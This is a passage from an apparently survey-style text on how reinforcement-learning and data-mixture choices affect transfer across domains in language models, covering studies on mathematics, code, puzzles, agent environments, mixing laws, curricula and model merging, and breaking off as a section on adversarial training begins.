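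Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of models alone, because the three models attempted the same tasks. This may be slightly too strong, because for each model they kept only tasks on which it had both succeeded and failed at least eight times. In function calling, that left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so adding a second model probably also added some tasks that the first had always passed or always failed.

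Adding benchmarks did not help in the same way. A second benchmark raised the score on customer service, but on function calling the mixture scored between its two sources, and on medical diagnosis the addition made almost no difference. All of these scores were lower than those of an untrained network with random weights (0.829, 0.807 and 0.678 on the three benchmarks). Training on other domains had apparently replaced generally useful information with patterns specific to those domains.

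Training on all three benchmarks lowered the scores only slightly. The combined network scored 0.908, 0.870 and 0.789, compared with 0.923, 0.879 and 0.793 for networks that each specialised in one benchmark. A developer who knows which domains matter can therefore cover them all with a single network, but shouldn't expect it to work in another domain.

Two benchmarks are also very few. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a transformer trained on a few dozen tasks did no better on new tasks than a method based only on the training tasks, and it needed thousands of tasks to learn the general method. Gill and colleagues may have found that variety of domains doesn't help, or only that two domains are far too few for it to start helping.

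## Do skills learned in one domain carry over to others?

If reinforcement learning on mathematics also made a model better at writing code, solving puzzles and using websites, a developer could train heavily on mathematics and skip most other domains. If it made the model worse at them, the developer would have to train on every domain that matters to users. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found both effects, sometimes in the same model.

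### Three explanations of a gain

If training on mathematics raises a model's score on logic puzzles, the model may have learned a *shared skill* that both domains need, such as checking each step against the conditions of the problem. It may instead have learned an *answer format*, such as putting the final answer where the scoring program reads it. Learning the format explained much of the gain from training on a single problem. Or the training may have *elicited* an ability the model already had, in which case almost any reinforcement learning might have done the same.

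A developer needs to know which explanation is right. A shared skill should help in any new domain that needs it. Better formatting stops helping once the format errors are gone, and elicitation can't supply what pre-training left out. Several controls help to tell the explanations apart:

- To detect a format effect, researchers can count right answers in the wrong form separately from wrong answers, or use a test on which the untrained model already follows the format.
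- To detect elicitation, they can give the untrained model many attempts at each problem, or train it on something unrelated. Elicitation is the likelier explanation if the untrained model eventually solves most of the same problems, or if unrelated training works just as well.
- To detect a shared skill, they can compare a training domain that should share the skill with one that shouldn't, using the same amount of training.

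### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 coding problems or 7,800 logic puzzles. Half of the mathematics problems were ordinary and half came from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They made 12 training passes through the mathematics problems, 15 through the coding problems and 25 through the puzzles.

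Before training, the model averaged 9.07% on two puzzle tests. Training on ordinary mathematics raised this to 24.08%, training on Countdown to 21.13%, and training on both to 22.42%. The average on two coding tests fell from 67.46% to 60.60% after ordinary mathematics and to 29.59% after Countdown, but only to 64.23% after both.

Li and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their view that shared logical reasoning explains the gain on puzzles from mathematics training. Most of the gain came from one test, Zebra, where the score rose from 0.27% to about 21%. The initial score was so close to zero that the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Training on code raised the Zebra score further, to 31.24%, and the puzzle average to 22.55%. A version of the same model that its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.50% on Zebra without any of this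 training, and training it on mathematics then lowered that score slightly.

In the other puzzle test, Knights and Knaves, the model must work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. Training on mathematics raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 10.14% to about 25%, which may reflect a skill common to both tasks. But that model started below the untuned one, which scored 17.86%, so something other than weak logic may have lowered its initial score.

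Another test in the study shows how much a model's score can depend on format, even when its mathematical ability is unchanged. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned model on Knights and Knaves, with every question in the same template. The same trained model then scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that template and 1.8% with the standard Qwen template.

The combined-training results also allow a small test of variety. For each domain, one can compare models trained on only one of the other two domains with a model trained on both.

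| Domain left out | No training | Trained on one other | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.48% | 29.47% (puzzles), 19.17% (code) | 32.06% |
| Code | 67.46% | 64.23% (mathematics), 71.35% (puzzles) | 44.90% |
| Puzzles | 9.07% | 22.42% (mathematics), 22.55% (code) | 25.34% |

Training on two domains gave slightly better results on mathematics and puzzles than training on either one alone, but far worse results on code. No one could have predicted the drop on code from the separate results. The gains of two or three points are uncertain because the mathematics average includes a 30-question exam, on which one more correct answer raises the exam score by 3.3 points.

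Training on all three domains gave the best average over the seven tests, 56.57%, compared with 50.89% for the best pair. The puzzle score was 49.73%, down from 61.98% when training on puzzles alone. Training included every tested domain, so the average reflects coverage rather than transfer to a new domain. The mixtures also seem to have combined the datasets without fixing the total number of problems, so adding a domain also added training problems.

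### Chat prompts that improve mathematics

Many chatbot requests have no single right answer for a program to check, so developers use a *reward model*, a separate model trained on human preferences, to score the whole response. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests.

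HumanEval is a coding test. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the tested model's answers to open-ended requests over GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
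| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Chat training nearly matched mathematical training on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematical training did slightly better on the harder AIME competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%, up from 7.7%). Results on open-ended requests varied much more, and large gains required both a reward model and prompts that resembled the test.

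Better formatting can't explain most of the gain on MATH500, because the untrained model gave a correctly reasoned answer in the wrong form only 1.8% of the time, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Elicitation, where training draws out skills the model already has, explains the pattern better. Training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4%, and the untrained model could already solve a third of the AIME problems when given 32 attempts at each. With the same number of attempts, the chat-trained model solved 36.7%, or three more problems out of 90. That small difference could reflect a new skill. The reward model may also give higher scores to correct reasoning, so training on chat might have taught some mathematics indirectly.

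The untrained model's formatting problems make the gains on code harder to interpret. Its HumanEval score dropped from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass of mathematical training, then reached 81.1% after five. A model is unlikely to forget how to program and relearn it from mathematics problems, and Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how fast each model learned the response format. A larger untrained model had written line breaks as literal symbols, and restoring them raised its score on another coding test from 9.8% to 43.1%. The researchers made this correction for all their models, but other format problems may have remained.

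Every run used the same number of prompts, so the study also bears on whether variety helps without extra prompts. With the reward model, switching from mathematics prompts to the broader web questions raised the AlpacaEval score by 13.5 points and left the MATH500 score practically unchanged. Replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.7 points, again with almost no loss in mathematics. This mixture still did worse on AlpacaEval than chat alone, so the relevance of the prompts explains the gain at least as well as their variety. General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers trained on 46 times as many web questions with answer checks, scored only 30.3%.

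The gains in mathematics may depend on the Qwen models, as they did in the experiments with random rewards. The researchers repeated four of the runs on a small Llama model, which started at 43.6% on MATH500 and ended between 42.6% and 47.8%.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples to false theorems, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 more false theorems, using a program to check each counterexample. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, but it had already reached 55% after fine-tuning, largely because the model had learned to put its answers in the required form. As a control, they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which the untrained model already followed the format. The model scored 83% before training, about the same after fine-tuning,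 and 88% after reinforcement learning. The five-point gain on GSM8K is probably a better estimate of the improvement in reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500, though GSM8K also left less room for improvement. Without a comparison to unrelated training, even those five points could come from eliciting ability the model already had.

The narrow training also carried over in a harmful way. The model was fine-tuned only on false statements, and the share of true theorems it identified as true in the training format fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a counterexample only for contradicting the theorem's conclusion raised this share to 66%, while a version that also gave partial credit for meeting the theorem's conditions raised it to 33%. Both versions were about equally good at finding counterexamples, so a test in the training domain would not have shown the difference.

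### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent takes a series of actions and has to read the result of each one. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 150 steps in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a request. ALFWorld is a simulated household, SciWorld is a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid. The table shows the results from one of their two starting models. The last column is the average change, in percentage points, across the three environments the agent had not trained in.

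| Training environment | Characters per observation | Actions per task | Gain at home | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. They fell least after training in environments that gave the agent a lot to read and required long plans. Training in a household simulator lowered these scores more than training on an abstract box puzzle, so realism mattered less than one might expect.

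The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that agents lose more in other environments when they gain more in the one they were trained on. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. It gained 68.4 points on Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent gained on ALFWorld, and still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and WebShop agents in other environments. But the four environments differ in many ways, and other properties could produce the same ranking.

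The researchers then changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in half of the training attempts. For the WebShop agent, this raised the average score in the other environments from 13.3% to 17.7%, almost back to the 18.0% it had before training. The ALFWorld and Sokoban agents improved by only about one point. With the other starting model, scores on Sokoban fell by two or three points. Tobin and colleagues similarly put extra objects in their training images. Adding text takes little work, because the developer doesn't have to build a new environment.

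In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). Eight of the ten resulting agents improved on average in the environments they had not trained in. The average gain in those environments was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 15 to 79 points in the environments the agents had trained in.

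These averages hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training the larger model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, and afterwards it searched for the important details. This is good evidence of a shared skill, because both tasks involve searching and the researchers observed the change in behaviour.

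Training in BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on the list. Training in TextCraft raised an agent's WebShop score to 38.3%, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0%.

### Why the two agent studies disagree

Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, so the choice of environments can't be the whole explanation. Training in ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score of the Llama agent in the table from 38.3% to 30.5% (another table in the same paper gives 17.8%). It raised the scores of the two Qwen models, from 15.3% to 21.9% and from 28.6% to 34.3%.

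A more likely reason is that the models were prepared differently. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues had to train it first to be able to measure a loss. They gave one starting model 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and fine-tuned the other on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Part of the later loss may therefore be forgetting of this recent training. For example, after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban, the WebShop score of the model with the 20 steps fell from 34.4% to about 15%, still well above the original model's score. Xi and colleagues used the Qwen models as released, so there was no such recent training to forget.

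Forgetting recent training doesn't explain every drop in score. Training in WebShop lowered the same Llama model's ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%, even though the model had not practised in ALFWorld. The model family may matter, since in the mathematics experiments Qwen models improved after many kinds of training and Llama models often did not.

The measures also differ. Liu and colleagues counted successful attempts and averaged them over the last four saved versions of each agent. Xi and colleagues averaged the score over eight attempts per task, and their versions of WebShop and BabyAI reward partial progress. An agent that got closer to the right product without finding it could therefore improve in Xi and colleagues' study but not in the other. Training both models from their released versions, in the same environments and with the same scoring method, would show how much each difference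 contributes.

### More environments on the same budget

Every agent in these comparisons trained in one or a few environments, and a general skill may need many more. Adding environments is usually called *environment scaling*, but *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for three different things: more attempts at a fixed benchmark, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. Transfer between tasks is much easier when the rules stay the same. In the study by Xi and colleagues, training only on the easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Testing an agent on more tasks in the same environment is therefore a poor way to tell whether it will cope in a new one.

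*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with 50, 75 or 85 software environments and tested them on a separate benchmark of tool use. Every model did better with more environments. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but we would expect a smaller gain from adding 10 environments than from adding 25. Training with fewer environments presumably also meant training on fewer tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of tasks.

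*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 problems about computer programs, either all of one kind (induction, which normally means working out a program from examples of what it does) or spread over four kinds. Training on four kinds gave better results on two mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. This supports variety when the number of problems is fixed. The improvement could have come from the combination, or from one of the three added kinds being better preparation for mathematics than induction. Training on 20,000 problems of each kind separately would show which.

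The largest test of this sort comes from Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, who wrote 400 small environments for reasoning, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. A program generates the problems in each environment and checks the answers. The difficulty adjusts to the model much as the simulator's ranges did for OpenAI's robot hand:

1. Each environment starts with its easiest problems.
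2. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level.
3. Once the range of levels reaches a set width, the program drops the easiest level each time it adds a new one.

The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Performance in the unseen environments improved consistently as the training set grew. Even a single environment can generate endless new problems and keep making them harder, so the models trained on few environments had not run out of new problems. Variety is therefore a more convincing explanation for the improvement here than in *EnvFactory*. The amount of computing may still have differed somewhat between models, because the training method discards any problem on which all of the model's attempts get the same reward and generates another one.

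The 50 test environments came from the same team and followed the same design principles as the training ones. Like the new tasks of Raventós and colleagues, they are roughly further draws from the same population as the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues also tested on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing. However, the original data were already diverse, and a model that has stopped improving on one dataset might benefit from any new data.

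Their other comparison is fairer to narrow training. Starting from a model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning, they trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, with the same training setup. The copy trained on the varied environments scored about 2 points higher on average over the six benchmarks. But the environments became harder as the model improved, while the difficulty of the mathematics problems stayed fixed. In a separate experiment within a single environment, adjusting the difficulty gave better results than keeping it fixed, so part of the 2-point gain may come from the adjusted difficulty rather than from variety.

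## What mixing costs, and how proportions and order change it

Li and colleagues found that a model trained on puzzles, mathematics and code was worse at puzzles than one trained on puzzles alone. Mixing sources often weakens performance on individual tasks in this way, because the sources must share the model's capacity and training time. A developer can reduce the loss by changing how much of each source to use and when to use it.

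### Limited capacity and limited practice

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, explain the cost with a simple picture of learning. Each domain needs a few common skills and a long list of rare ones, and a model of limited size learns whichever skills reduce its training loss most. Basic skills such as grammar and arithmetic serve every domain, so mixing does them little harm. Rare skills mostly serve a single domain, and they compete for the remaining capacity. Even a skill that the model has room for can suffer, because the model gets less practice at it. For each domain,

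loss ≈ c·x⁻ᵇ + A·(Dh)⁻ᵃ + E

x is how many of the domain's skills the model learns, D is the total amount of training data, and h is the domain's share of that data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and capacity, and the other letters are constants for that domain.

In an invented example with b = 1, two equally hard domains that share no skills compete for a model's capacity. If each supplies half the data, each gets half the capacity, and the loss from unlearned skills is twice that of a specialist model of the same size. If the split is 80 to 20, the larger domain gets only twice as much capacity as the smaller, because the model soon learns the larger domain's common skills and only rarer ones remain. The loss from unlearned skills is then 1.5 times the specialist's in the larger domain and three times the specialist's in the smaller.

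If capacity were the only limit, the best training mixture would have the same proportions as the situations the system will meet. Dai and Zheng derive this result but point out that experiments contradict it. The practice term accounts for the difference, since it moves the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. So even a developer who knows exactly what users will ask shouldn't copy the proportions of their requests.

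They checked the formula against 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures not used to fit it, its predictions were off by 1.5% on average, compared with 2.2% for the best rival formula, which has about seven times as many adjustable constants. This supports the theory, although a formula can fit well even if the causes it assumes are wrong.

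### More contexts, slower learning

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, measured the downside of variety in an artificial language, where they could change the variety and nothing else. They inserted 100 "facts", pairs of words that belong together like Paris and France, into sequences made from ten templates. The templates differed in the statistics of the surrounding words, in the position of the fact, or in both. Every fact appeared about equally often, but in a single template in one version of the training data and in up to nine in others. They then tested whether a small transformer could complete a fact in a template where it had never appeared during training.

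After about 3,000 training steps, a moderate number of templates per fact gave the best results in this test. Models trained on more varied data were still learning the facts themselves, but they had caught up by 16,000 steps. Most models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates still failed at that point, and more training did not help them. When the templates always put the fact in the same place, however, low variety caused only a slight delay.

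The models trained with too little variety recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates but failed in new ones. The models trained with a lot of variety did poorly in both at first. A developer could use the same comparison to decide what to do next. Adding variety may help if a model does much better in familiar templates than in new ones, and training for longer may help if it does poorly in both.

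The same network eventually learned the facts from highly varied data, so lack of capacity did not cause the delay. The researchers traced it to the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of word. When they copied that layer from a well-trained model and froze it, the speed of learning no longer depended on the variety of the data. A longer run can remove this cost, which differs from the one that Dai and Zheng describe.

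The ICML 2026 version of *Facts in Stats* concludes that the best level of variety depends on the training budget. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since studies that stop training early will tend to find narrower data better. But the network was tiny, and the test was mild, because the model had already seen both the fact and the template and only their combination was new.

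### A formula for the proportions

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that a fairly simple formula predicts how a language model's loss depends on its *mixture weights*, the shares of training data that come from each source. With the size of the model and the amount of data fixed, the loss on domain i is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Each r is a mixture weight. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and kᵢ sets the size of the rest. Data from domain j help with domain i when tᵢⱼ is negative and hurt when it is positive. When Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to five broad kinds of text, most pairs of domains hardly affected each other. Dialogue helped with internet text, while mathematical and programming data made predictions of prose worse.

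Here is an example with two domains, code and prose. The coefficients are invented. If r is the share of code and s = 1 − r is the share of prose, let

code loss = 1 + 2 exp(−3r − s)

prose loss = 2 + exp(−2s)

Prose therefore helps a little with code, and code does nothing for prose. Suppose code makes up a fraction w of what users will ask for. The developer wants to minimise w times the code loss plus (1 − w) times the prose loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

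r = ¼ [1 + ln 2 + ln(w / (1 − w))]

For a target that is half code, the best training mixture is 42% code. For a target that is 80% code, it is 77%.

| Code in training | Code loss | Prose loss | Average, half-code target | Average, 80%-code target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.736 | 2.135 | 1.936 | 1.816 |
| 42% | 1.318 | 2.313 | **1.816** | 1.517 |
| 77% | 1.158 | 2.631 | 1.895 | **1.452** |
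| 100% | 1.100 | 3.000 | 2.050 | 1.480 |

A small error in the proportions does little harm, and preparing for the wrong target does much more. An even split would give 1.819 on the half-code target, almost the same as the best mixture. Once code makes up more than about 91% of the target, the best training set contains no prose, even though prose helps with code. Under the formula, either mixing or specialising can be best, depending on the target.

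The developer doesn't need to know the composition of the target. Ye and colleagues can estimate it along with the other coefficients, but they need a sample of the target to measure the loss on. In their main test, the training data came from one large collection of text and the target was another. They trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, extrapolated the results to longer training and a larger model, and then fitted the formula. A model with a billion parameters, trained on the mixture they chose, needed 73% as many steps to match one trained on the collection's default mixture. By the end of training, it was as good as the default model would have been after an estimated 48% more steps.

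The trial runs, though, appear to have used more than five times as much computing as the final run, measured as parameters times training tokens. The method saves computing only if the final model is much larger or the developer reuses the results.

### Choosing weights with small models

*FastMix* (2026) describes two methods, DoReMi and RegMix, that also begin with small models. DoReMi trains one small model and adjusts the domain weights during training, giving more weight to domains where the loss is still high relative to a reference model's. It then uses the resulting weights to train the large model. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the domain weights, and uses the mixture with the best predicted performance.

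DoReMi doesn't use a sample of the target, which suits a developer who doesn't know what the model will face, but it therefore can't favour the sources that matter most for that target. Ye and colleagues found that their own mixture gave a lower loss than two DoReMi mixtures, but they had chosen theirs using data from the test collection, which gave it an advantage.

RegMix relies on small and large models ranking mixtures in the same order, which the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls rank invariance. The evidence for this is fairly good, as long as the small models aren't too small. In *Olmix* (2026), models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as models with a billion did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model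 to find a mixture that then did better than a manually tuned one on a model twice the size. In robotics, *ProMix* (2026) used a model with 15 million parameters to choose weights for models with up to 7 billion. The gain over equal weights was between 7.3% and 11.4% at every size.

Other work finds that the best mixture changes with scale, as Dai and Zheng's formula implies. They fitted it to models with 200 million parameters, calculated the best mixture for 700 million, and trained models of that size on both the new mixture and the one that was best for the small models. The new mixture gave a lower loss, and a second test, from 122 million parameters to a billion, had the same result. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) predict the loss from the model's size, the amount of data and the mixture weights, but the simpler version of their formula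 implies that one mixture is best at every scale.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a proof that the best ratio of factual to ordinary web text can change considerably as models grow. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models also give inaccurate guidance on hard skills such as mathematics and code, because they have had too little training to perform well on them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its formula, and reports higher benchmark accuracy than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time.

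These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.9 across many mixtures means that trials on a small model can separate good mixtures from bad ones, but may still misidentify the best of the top few. If the loss is as flat near its minimum as in the example of code and prose, that mistake raises the loss only slightly. Small trials are probably good enough to avoid a bad mixture, and correcting for scale adds a modest improvement.

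A bigger limitation for this debate is that the formulas need a measured loss to predict. Dai and Zheng leave unseen domains to future work. A developer who measures loss only on known sources will get the best weights for those sources, and the procedure won't favor variety that would help only in situations nobody has sampled.

### Easy problems first

The weights can also change during training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that earlier methods gave inconsistent results because they set the coefficients of their implicit mixing formulas inaccurately. Their method re-estimates the coefficients during training. It improved on weights learned from shorter runs by up to 12 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) instead aims to get every monitored skill up to a minimum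 level with as little data as possible, which suits a developer who cares more about the weakest skill than about average performance.

Most research on training order has tested whether it helps to present easy examples before hard ones, which Bengio and colleagues named *curriculum learning* in 2009. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that on standard tasks a random order did about as well as an easy-to-hard one, which helped mainly when training was short or the data were noisy.

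Reinforcement learning could be a better case for curricula, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Xi and colleagues split the tasks in each of their five agent environments into an easy and a hard half and trained two models on them in different orders. They conclude that easy-to-hard training is best in most cases, but by their overall scores it was the best of the five arrangements they tried in five of the ten cases. It beat hard-to-easy training in nine, by about 2 points on average, and beat a mixture of both halves in seven, with an average advantage of only 0.6 points. Training itself raised every overall score by at least 9 points, and most by more than 40, so the order made a comparatively small difference.

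### A curriculum based on transfer

A curriculum could also be based on how much each domain helps with others, rather than on difficulty. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on one of six domains at a time, using 1,000 problems and two passes through them in each case. They tested the models on simulation, which means working out the inputs or outputs of a computer program. Training on questions about tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. If some domains help the others more, a developer might want to train on those more often.

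Their method, the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, finds such domains during training by comparing the gradients of different domains. It works as follows:

1. Train on each domain in turn for five rounds, so that every domain has an initial score.
2. Draw one domain at random. Domains with high scores are more likely to come up, and so, to a lesser extent, are domains that have rarely come up before.
3. Take 64 problems from that domain, have the model write four answers to each, and update the model.
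4. Calculate the domain's *learnability*. This is high when the answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones, and zero when all four get the same reward.
5. Compress the gradient to 4,096 numbers and add it to a running average for that domain.
6. After every second update, calculate each domain's *transferability*. This is the average cosine between its running gradient and those of the other domains, rescaled so that the lowest is near 0 and the highest near 1.
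7. Add 0.2 times the learnability (in standardised units) to 0.8 times the transferability, move the domain's score 30% of the way towards the result, and return to step 2.

A positive cosine means training on one domain should also help with the other, and a negative cosine means it should hurt. Yang and colleagues compared the curriculum with three alternatives that used the same data and compute. The table shows average accuracy over 14 tests.

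| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| Domains equally often | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0% | 29.7% |
| Learnability only | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| Transfer-Aware Curriculum | 33.9% | 31.3% |

The curriculum scored 2.1 points higher than equal sampling on both models. When it used learnability alone, about half the training was on science problems, where the Qwen model was learning fast, and this did little for the other domains. The full method emphasized science for a while and then shifted to tables.

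Mathematics and code had the least transferable gradients. Yang and colleagues suspect that pre-training had already covered these subjects so heavily that further practice only sharpened existing skills. This weakens the case that intensive mathematics training will improve reasoning in general. Their curriculum gave mathematics a smaller share than equal sampling did, yet the Llama model scored higher on MATH-500 with the curriculum (46.9% versus 41.9%).

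They also report that equal sampling beat training on any single domain, on every target. However, the mixed training set apparently had six times as many problems as each single-domain set, so the amount of data, rather than its variety, could explain much of the difference.

This method is in tension with the measure of variety by Jung and colleagues, which gives a training set a high score when its gradients point in many different directions. The curriculum prefers domains whose gradients agree with the rest. That makes sense if the aim is to do well in the six training domains, and the 14 tests all belonged to those domains. But the curriculum will give little weight to a domain that needs an unusual skill, although training on that domain may be the only way to prepare a model for some situations.

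### One domain after another

A developer can also finish training on one domain before starting the next, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, a severe loss of earlier skills during later training. Such forgetting can undo the benefits of variety. Behnia and colleagues took a network trained on highly varied data and retrained it on data with little variety. The network still handled facts in new templates when they retrained only its final layer, but its performance in new templates fell when they retrained the whole network.

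Keeping some of the old data in the mixture can prevent this. Ye and colleagues took a small language model already trained on general text and continued its training on mixtures of that text and Python code. Using only four trial mixtures, their formula predicted the largest share of code that would leave the loss on general text unchanged. A model trained with that share kept its general ability and improved at Python.

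Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in one environment after another lost little of what they had learned earlier, though training in all the environments together gave a better overall balance. But Liu and colleagues' agents lost much of their recent WebShop training after practice in other environments, so low forgetting isn't guaranteed.

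### Specialists merged afterwards

A third option is to train a separate specialist in each domain, without competition from the other domains, and then combine the specialists into one model that covers them all. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared this with mixed training in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions, and using tools as an agent. All the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on 14 million examples. Each of the five specialists then got 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and a single mixed model got 1,000 steps on all five datasets.

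The simplest way to merge specialists, averaging their parameters, worked fairly badly, with a mean score of 53.7 over nine tests. A method that keeps only the larger changes, and resolves cases where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, reached 61.0 without further training. The best method was *distillation*, in which the new model writes its own answers and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the specialist in the relevant domain. In the table, "merged" refers to this method.

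| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | Instructions (IFBench) | Tool use (BFCL v3) | Mean of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Specialist in that domain | 77.7 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 59.1 | – |
| Merged | 80.6 | 63.3 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 63.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 |

Mixed training did about as well as merging with 58.3% of the computing time. When the specialists got only 200 steps each, which made the budgets similar, the mixed model was ahead by 4.15 points on average. It also beat the full specialists in three of the four domains in the table, although it trained far less on each one. For example, tool-use problems made up about 12% of the mixed data, so the mixed model trained on them for the equivalent of roughly 120 steps, compared with the specialist's 400.

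Interference was therefore small here, and much smaller than in the experiment with puzzles, mathematics and code. One likely reason is that extensive earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model the basics of most of these domains. Training on any of the other four domains alone did not improve tool use, because their problems involve no tools, but combining them with tool-use problems did. Coding was the exception. Merging the coding specialist with the mathematics specialist lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 60.4, although the merged model did better at mathematics than the mathematics specialist.

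Depth first, breadth later is thus a workable plan but not obviously a better one. Its main advantage may be practical, since a team can adjust each specialist's influence during the merge, and some leading laboratories use it despite the extra cost. Mixed training also severely weakened the model's ability to check the intermediate steps of its own work, a drawback that does not appear in the test scores. A developer who relies on that ability to catch mistakes in unfamiliar situations might accept the higher cost of separate specialists.

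## Does resistance to one kind of attack carry over to others?

Attackers look for whatever a model's training left out, so a defence that works only on familiar attacks may offer little protection against a new one. Ordinary training is different, because a developer who mixes mathematics with code can expect users to ask for both. The evidence on whether resistance carries over came first from image classifiers, then from reading comprehension, and most recently from chatbots.

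Adversarial training, which aims to keep the loss L small after the most damaging permitted change to each input, makes the dependence on familiar attacks explicit. Write S for the set of permitted changes, y for the correct answer to an input x, and θ for the parameters of the model f. Training looks for

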